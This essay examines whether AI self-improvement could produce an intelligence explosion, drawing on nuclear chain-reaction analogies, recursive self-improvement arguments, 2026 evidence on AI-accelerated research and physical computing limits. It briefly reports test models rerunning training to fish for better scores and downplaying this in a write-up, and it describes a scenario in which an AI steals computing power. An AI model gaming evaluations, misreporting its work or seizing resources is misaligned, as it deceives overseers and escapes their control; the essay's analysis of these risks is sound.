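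Actual weapons improved in stages. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. (These figures are based on the weight of the whole bomb, most of which is not fuel.) A later case study, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, calculates that the first step alone equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

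Fission made this jump possible. Using more TNT could not have, because each extra kilogram adds the same 4.6 megajoules. A similar jump in AI would come from a new principle of learning or computing rather than another trillionfold increase in compute. Such a principle may exist, but the nuclear jump was so large because of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace sees "no obvious analog in AI" to that gap.

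A new principle doesn't always bring a jump either. Grace's example is turbojet cars, which can in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines. The first to overtake piston-engine cars were only slightly faster, and then they kept improving. Early nuclear bombs could likewise have been no better than a weak chemical bomb. She argues that critical mass prevented this, because a device with too little fuel, or with fuel too poorly contained, does not explode at all.

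A commenter objected that engineers can build very small nuclear weapons, such as the American Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. That is true, but the projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so even this weapon was nearly 300 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. Early designers would have had great difficulty making a bomb only slightly better than a chemical one.

### Did the bomb also make destruction cheaper?

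An explosive can be far lighter than the alternatives without being any cheaper. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, estimates that making one more early nuclear bomb cost about $25 million, against $21 million for TNT with the same energy. AI Impacts repeats the comparison in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent: $16,800 for an early nuclear bomb, about $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate, another common explosive. Including development costs raises the figure for the early bombs to $111,000. The evidence is thin, and the chemical figures cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. But there is no sign that the cost of explosive energy fell abruptly in 1945.

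The atomic bomb's effects on cities were also less unusual than its physics. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries on 10 March 1945, about as many as died at Hiroshima. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, including development costs. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper per death than firebombing. On these measures, nuclear weapons overtook older ones within a few years, which is fast but not a leap of several thousand years of progress.

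One commenter on the post thought cost was the wrong measure and suggested using the time it takes to destroy each target. The Tokyo raid took nearly 300 heavy bombers, while the Hiroshima attack took one bomber carrying the bomb, plus a few escorts. Grace makes a similar point about her own figures. Planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried, so the cost of delivering an explosion may have dropped suddenly even though the cost of the explosive did not. Each side is right about its own measure. Almost any history looks smooth on one graph and abrupt on another, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will jump has to decide beforehand which measure to track.

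The relevant measure for the dominance claim is who would win a conflict. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about whether it could have. Some think it had a decisive advantage and declined to use it. Others point out that it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and slow bombers that jet fighters could shoot down.

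A leap in energy per kilogram evidently isn't enough to give anyone control of the world. Making nuclear bombs in quantity also took years. AI could be more abrupt in this respect, since anyone with a working program and enough chips can copy it in minutes.

### How a chain reaction becomes critical

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of them escape or get absorbed, and others split further nuclei. Physicists write k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, then after n generations it has

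N = N₀kⁿ

Suppose a chain reaction starts with a million neutrons and runs for 1,000 generations. If k is 0.99, about 43 neutrons remain. If k is 1.01, there are about 21 billion. A 2 per cent difference in k changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million, as the number of neutrons falls when k is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has used this threshold as a warning since the 2000s. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a stadium in Chicago. On 2 December 1942 the team withdrew a control rod until k reached 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when the count had risen about 16,000-fold. At a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. A pile with 57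 layers therefore behaved very differently from one with 56.

Fermi did not assume this. He had calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. He could also use measurements from the smaller piles, because a steady trickle of stray neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). That level is 10 times the trickle when k is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The readings climb ever faster as the pile grows, and someone who plots their inverse can see where it will reach zero. A sharp threshold may therefore be easy to predict for anyone who understands the process and measures the right quantity.

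He also knew how far he could safely go. About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds or more late, and they slow the reaction enough for people to control it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how narrow this margin is. Once k passes about 1.0065, the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons and grows too fast for anyone to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that his understanding saved Chicago, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

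### Is there a critical mass for minds?

Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles less than a decade after the first one was built. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, but he described this passage and the next as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

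In Yudkowsky's version, the neutrons are improvements to an AI. If each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out. If it leads to more than one, the process accelerates. He supports the idea with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their genes, and their lines separated just a few million years ago, but only humans have gone to the Moon. He guesses that in our ancestors one mental advance made the next more useful, which led to further advances. He acknowledges that this is a single example, produced by a process very unlike engineering.

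He also calls the analogy to AI inexact because each discovery is different, and the next may be easier or harder. This weakens the analogy a good deal. Fissions are all alike, so physicists can measure k once and use it for the next thousand generations. But an engineer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and, to use Yudkowsky's example, no one could repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

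Another difference is that improvements to an AI would themselves change k. In a simple pile, k depends on the uranium and how the builders arrange it, and extra neutrons don't change it. In AI, improvements could raise k if a smarter AI finds better ones, or lower it if the AI has already used up the easy ones. Even if we knew that k was above 1 this year, we would not know what it will be next year.

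Grace warns that critical mass explains why a particular pile goes from nearly inert to violently active, but not why bombs became thousands of times more powerful than TNT. That happened because nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. Ordinary explosives also rely on chain reactions. In her later post, she argues that criticality may have kept weak nuclear bombs from coming first, but didn't determine how large the gain in power would be. So even if AI does have a critical mass, crossing it would not necessarily bring a gain as large as the one from TNT to nuclear bombs.

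### Why explosions stop

The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds (64 kilograms) of uranium, of which about 1.38 per cent fissioned, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Little Boy and Fat Man* (2014). That is slightly less than 0.9 kilograms. Atomic Archive's *Little Boy Bomb* explains that the reaction stopped because the energy it released blew the bomb apart. The uranium spread out, more neutrons escaped, and k fell below 1.

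If every fission had caused two more, a single neutron would have needed about 80 doublings to split that much uranium. Six more doublings would have used up the rest. The reaction was doubling in well under a millionth of a second and had 98 per cent of its fuel left, but it stopped because its own growth destroyed the conditions it needed. Even if all the uranium had split, the yield would have risen only from 15,000 tons of TNT to about 1.1 million.

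A reaction can start well above the threshold and still achieve little if k keeps falling. If k starts at 1.2 and falls by 1 per cent with each generation, the number of neutrons grows for 19 generations, peaks at less than six times the original number, and then declines.

The whole technology levelled off too. Engineers put the practical maximum for thermonuclear weapons at about 6 million times the power of TNT by weight, and the best weapons had reached 5 million by 1960. The leap to nuclear weapons equalled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but designers then achieved most of the remaining improvement within 15 years. Relativity sets a higher limit for any energy source. A kilogram of matter can't release more than mc², which is only about 1,100 times what a kilogram of uranium releases in fission.

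People who fear AI can fairly answer that a limit on its capability is no comfort if the limit is high enough. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the example of a bullet, which can't go infinitely fast but can still pierce skin. The limit may also be higher than experts think. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, it exploded with about three times the expected yield because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it was inert. These points are a good reply to anyone who thinks that limits make AI safe, and they support taking the dominance claim seriously. They don't support the near-unlimited claim, because the 1954 bomb still had a definite yield, and a bomb that can destroy any city still can't do most of what people want from a god.

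### What an analogy can prove

Scott Alexander complained about the exchange on his blog, writing that if we compare AI to cases where people were wrong to worry, we conclude that we shouldn't worry, and if we compare it to cases where they were right, we conclude that we should. The example of the Byzantine engineer can support either conclusion, depending on whether AI is more like the bomb, which was five centuries away, or the cannon, which arrived in five decades. A reader of Astral Codex Ten chose aviation instead. It went from the Wright brothers to jumbo jets in about 60 years. Over the next half-century, aircraft stayed much the same but became roughly 30 per cent more fuel-efficient.

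Nuclear weapons show that technology can have thresholds and enormous jumps, so nobody can rule them out for AI on the ground that technology always improves gradually. But nuclear weapons can't show that AI has a critical mass, that a jump must come or that it would be unlimited, because those claims require evidence about AI itself.

Physicists had evidence of this sort long before they had a nuclear bomb. In the 1870s they could calculate that a Sun made of burning coal would last only a few thousand years, and that one heated by its own contraction would last tens of millions. Many geologists thought the Earth was older than that. Something in the Sun was apparently releasing far more energy than any known process could, although nobody would identify it for decades.

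The human brain is similar evidence for AI. It shows that a kilogram and a half of matter can support human intelligence on about 20 watts, which is a strong reason to think that AGI is possible. But physicists could already see the Sun shining, and they could estimate from its brightness roughly how powerful the unknown source had to be. Nobody has observed a mind with near-unlimited abilities that would need a similar explanation.

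The Manhattan Project also had to consider a chain reaction that turned out to be impossible. Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the loss was always at least 1.6 times the gain, so the reaction would die out. By calculating the gains and losses for each material, the physicists learned that uranium can sustain a chain reaction and air can't.

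## Could self-improvement raise AI's capability without limit?

An AI might design a better AI, which might then design a better one still. Many people who expect godlike AI base their argument on this loop, called recursive self-improvement. They reason that if each improvement makes the next one easier, nothing will stop the process. But how fast AI improves doesn't determine how far it can improve, just as a car's acceleration doesn't determine its top speed.

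### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good made the case in 1965, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would be better designers still, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that this "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

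Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that designs machines better than any human can improve on human designs but may not be able to improve much on its own design. Good also doesn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in 2010. He writes AI for a machine at the human level, AI+ for one above it, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. The step to AI+ assumes that engineers build AI by a method they can extend. (Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a child ten times as clever.)

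The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 100 generations the last is nearly 13,800 times as intelligent as the first. If instead each generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the gains are 10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on, and intelligence never reaches 2.7 times its starting level, however many generations there are. There is no explosion in this second series, even though every machine designs a better one, as Good expected.

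Chalmers supports proportionality with an example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Both objections seem right. Chalmers did recognise diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, but one example from the 1930s and 1940s is little reason to dismiss that obstacle.

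### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI uses its intelligence to develop better algorithms or to obtain faster or more chips, which then make it more intelligent. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and describes what would happen if they were low, moderate or high.

If returns on self-improvement are low, progress soon stalls. For example, if an AI's performance is only the natural logarithm of the work it invests, one that starts with 100 units of work gets a return of 4.605. Reinvesting that raises the return to 4.650, and then to 4.651, where it practically stops. With moderate returns, AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and the economy grows faster, perhaps doubling every month to every year, but no single system gets far ahead of the others. With high returns, an AI rewrites its own software and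 buys or steals more computing power, improving enormously before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky thinks high returns from self-improvement are likely because humans have achieved so much without it. They invented agriculture, science and computers, and built further inventions on each of them, but they never used these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its capability to grow much faster than humanity's has.

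This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than human civilisation did, but it doesn't establish how much faster or for how long. Yudkowsky himself presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

### What a growth equation can and can't show

The disagreement fits into one equation. Let I be an AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c·I^a

where c sets the pace and the exponent a measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. A more capable AI does more research, which raises a. Later discoveries are harder to make, which lowers it. If a is below 1, growth continues but becomes slower in percentage terms. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and I becomes infinite at a definite time.

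With a = 1.5, c = 1 and a starting ability of 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2. We can add a ceiling K by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − I/K), which slows growth as I approaches K. The table shows all these cases, with an arbitrary ceiling of 10,000 in the last column.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.5 with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 4 |
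| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | 372 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | about 7,000 |
| 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | no solution | just under 10,000 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no solution | just under 10,000 |

Up to time 1.9, the curve with a ceiling is almost the same as the curve that goes to infinity. Someone watching the AI improve at that point would see rapid acceleration in both cases and could not tell from it whether there was a ceiling at 10,000, at a trillion, or not at all. By time 10, exponential growth without a ceiling has overtaken the "explosive" curve that has one. The exponent determines how soon the AI gets near the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

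The equation reaches infinity because it leaves out the ceiling. No physical quantity in an AI system, such as its number of chips or calculations per second, can become infinite at time 2, so the equation must fail before then. We can't use it to work out whether it will fail at twice human ability or a billion times human ability.

Forecasters have made this mistake before. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. As Thorstad recounts, a model published in 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The curve fit past growth quite well, but people then began to have fewer children, which the equation didn't allow for.

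The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a well-known hyperbolic model of AI growth. He assumes that an AI's effort to improve itself grows in proportion to its intelligence, and that each unit of improvement gets easier in the same proportion. Its intelligence therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current level. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, about three days later.

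Bostrom based the second assumption on the history of computing. He supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put roughly constant effort into improving them. Thorstad replies that the effort grew. Keeping chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so improvement was getting harder. He also doubts that intelligence doubled whenever the hardware did.

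### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

Thorstad disputes the broader claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, not just an argument that it could be true. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas get harder to find after people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, the United States approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) spent on drug research. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. AI systems doing research might be faster and remember more than people, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem, so changing the researcher doesn't remove it.

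He is right that AI would face diminishing returns, but they don't always prevent acceleration. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold. The research effort needed to keep up that pace rose only 18-fold, which is roughly the fifth root of that increase. Progress would have accelerated if each doubling of chip capacity had itself increased the amount of useful research by more than about 15 per cent. Better chips could have that effect if the researchers were AIs rather than humans, because better chips can run more AIs.

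This calculation shows that diminishing returns are not enough to rule out the loop. As Thorstad acknowledges, even many arguments for an explosion include them. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty. The calculation doesn't show that AI research will accelerate, because the figure for AI software may be very different from the one for chips.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

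The chess example is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings already use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a computer that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Both descriptions are correct, so such measures can't show whether intelligence itself grows exponentially. People who expect an intelligence explosion face the same problem, since they can't just choose the scale with the steeper curve. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much a better AI speeds up research, which people can now begin to measure directly.

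His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. The parts of the work that AI can't speed up limit the pace of the whole, as they do for a billion copies working on one project. A fast and sustained loop therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything, including mining materials and building factories. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, whereas uranium in a reactor doesn't try to push the control rods out. An AI short of chips might find an algorithm that needs fewer. This ability should remove many bottlenecks, but it can't guarantee a way around every one.

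Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues, who take recursive self-improvement seriously, cite his paper and also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. His case is much weaker against a shorter period of acceleration. He says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI several times better at research than any human team would fall within that range, and could still be superhuman.

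### Can AI do AI research yet?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project alone. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. They had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. The researchers compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

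Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. On a more generous count, Sol's achieved 35 per cent, but it slowed training considerably, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

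Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, apparently because it remembered the human method from its training data and rebuilt part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

This is good evidence that the models could not yet run the loop by themselves. But it comes from a single hard task, and most human ideas for new training methods don't lead to publishable results either. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

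OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents succeeded at research tasks in ordinary work inside the company. Their estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. People therefore still have a central part in the research.

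### Is research already speeding up?

AI can accelerate research well before it can replace researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this effect in a small randomised trial (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the better model made them 1.8 times as fast. The trial covered only one task, which suits AI well because the result is easy to measure. But it tests an essential link in the self-improvement loop, whether a better model speeds up research.

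METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, examining data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a rough estimate of AI's share as about 80 per cent.

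The figure of two warrants caution. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the best evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

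Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested another explanation for an earlier jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. That model may have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow towards its old pace. METR's finding about compute is evidence against model size explaining the whole year's progress, and METR had seen internal data that outside forecasters lacked.

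Other measures point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used economic models to interpret the increase and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

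Anthropic's employees gave the most dramatic figure, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's progress might only have doubled. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and doesn't help with the rest. The work as a whole then goes about twice as fast. If AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the work would still go only about 2.2 times as fast, so further acceleration would depend on AI taking over more kinds of work.

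The evidence indicates that better models speed up research and that faster research is producing better models sooner. This loop can probably accelerate, and at one leading company it probably has. The acceleration has surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating or has sped up only once. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old pace, the next five years will bring what used to take ten. If the pace instead doubles every year, reaching 32 times the old pace in the fifth year, the same five years will bring what used to take 62. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study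 and is not confident that it found them all.

### What if only speed explodes?

The simplest argument for a singularity is about speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI does the research. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI does the next two years' work in one year, then the next in six months, and the next in three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, when speed becomes infinite.

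A singularity would require every part of the work of improving computers to speed up equally. If each doubling of computer speed includes six months of chip manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten, 20 doublings take at least ten years. Computers would then be about a million times faster, but there would be no singularity.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who co-wrote the DeepMind report on superintelligence, asks whether an explosion in speed would also be an explosion in intelligence. He imagines a simulated world full of intelligent programs. If engineers run the whole simulation a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change within it, because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. They could detect only that the world outside seems to have slowed down. People outside would see the inhabitants act much faster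 but make exactly the same decisions as before.

The result is different if only the thinker speeds up. It has more time to consider each observation, so it should make better decisions. But it doesn't get more observations, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. A doctor who could study an X-ray for a thousand years would notice more than one who had a minute, but would eventually need another X-ray or a blood test to learn anything new.

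An AI whose only advantage over humans was speed could still count as superhuman if it did a year's work in an hour, and it could have a great advantage in any conflict that depends on reacting quickly. But speed alone wouldn't let it answer questions that no amount of thinking can settle.

### Does intelligence have a maximum?

Capability at noughts and crosses clearly has an upper limit. A player who never makes a mistake can't lose, and no intelligence can play better than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it would take far more resources than anyone has, so programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter uses these games to show that capability can have an upper limit whether or not anyone can reach it.

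The universal measure of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg also has an upper limit. Scores run from zero to one, and the maximum belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it.

A different scale can make the same progress look infinite. Suppose a chess program's skill is I, with perfect play at 1, and we report 1/(1 − I) instead. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 then becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity, although the change of scale doesn't make the program play any better. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99.

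Even if intelligence has an upper limit, AI could still be powerful and dangerous. Hutter allows that a tiny advantage might be decisive among very capable AIs, as it can be in a race. Humans may also be far below the limit. Hutter sees no good argument that they are near it and expects that much more intelligent machines are possible, though he thinks it unclear whether this would count as an intelligence explosion.

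Software has limits of its own. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time provably needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million. Even a superintelligence could reduce that by only about 2 per cent. It might find a shortcut if it knew more about the items, or use a faster computer, but it couldn't keep improving the method forever.

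Nobody knows the corresponding minimum for research or for general intelligence. Models can probably improve a lot, since people learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than today's models read. If training algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, as they have recently, they would be 59,000 times as efficient after a decade. But on a fixed set of computers, software improvement must end when the algorithms are as good as they can be, and Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible for a similar reason. After that point, further progress requires more or better hardware, which takes money, energy and factories and is ultimately limited by physics.

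Self-improvement could carry AI far beyond human ability, perhaps within years, but only up to the best that algorithms can do with the available hardware and information. Anyone claiming that AI's capability would be nearly unlimited would have to show that this maximum is high enough for particular feats, such as stopping ageing. They could not show this from AI's rate of improvement, however fast.

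## How far off are the limits set by physics, and could AI get past them?

Every AI runs on a physical machine, which takes up space, uses energy and gives off heat. Physicists have derived limits on computing from these facts alone, and the limits hold for any material or design. AI can't get past them by improving itself unless the physics is wrong. How much they restrict AI therefore depends on how far they are above what present machines can do, and on how sure we can be of the physics.

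### Landauer's limit and a way around it

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for a little over 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. The known laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same one. If a memory cell held either a 0 or a 1 and now holds a 0 in both cases, the difference must survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Physicists in France and Germany measured this heat for the first time in 2012.

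By the formula, the minimum energy for each erasure at 3 kelvins is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and some steps in a computation erase nothing. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the operation NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, because each output has only one possible input. The operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps. It could draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards, so in principle a calculation has no minimum energy use.

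Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing it, which again uses at least Landauer's minimum energy. A reversible computer also has to store its intermediate results or run backwards to clear them, so it needs more memory or more time. Reversible computing could greatly raise the limit on computation per unit of energy, but nobody knows by how much.

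### The fastest possible kilogram

In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Critics objected, among other things, that he had misread the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Lloyd instead used a later theorem, under which a system with energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. A kilogram of matter with all its energy devoted to computing could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

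Lloyd's computer would have a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees, and he compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one mistake in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Unless engineers can make computing almost perfectly reversible, heat will keep them far below the physical limit on speed.

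### Memory, distance and gravity

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, and Lloyd puts the real maximum for a kilogram in a litre at about 2 × 10³¹ bits. A laptop with a terabyte of storage holds about 8 × 10¹², so there is plenty of room for improvement. But a finite machine can store only a finite amount, and none could hold a complete record of a universe much larger than itself.

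Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach it. A person would hardly notice the delay, but a processor running at 3 billion cycles per second would complete about 200 million cycles before the message arrived.

The faster an AI thinks, the more the speed of light limits its size. A nerve signal takes very roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain, and light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time. An AI that thought at human speed could therefore be the size of a continent and still be as closely connected as a brain. If it thought a million times faster, it would have to fit within three metres to be as closely connected. An AI spread over the whole planet could work as a single mind if it thought slowly,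 but it would have to split into many minds to think fast.

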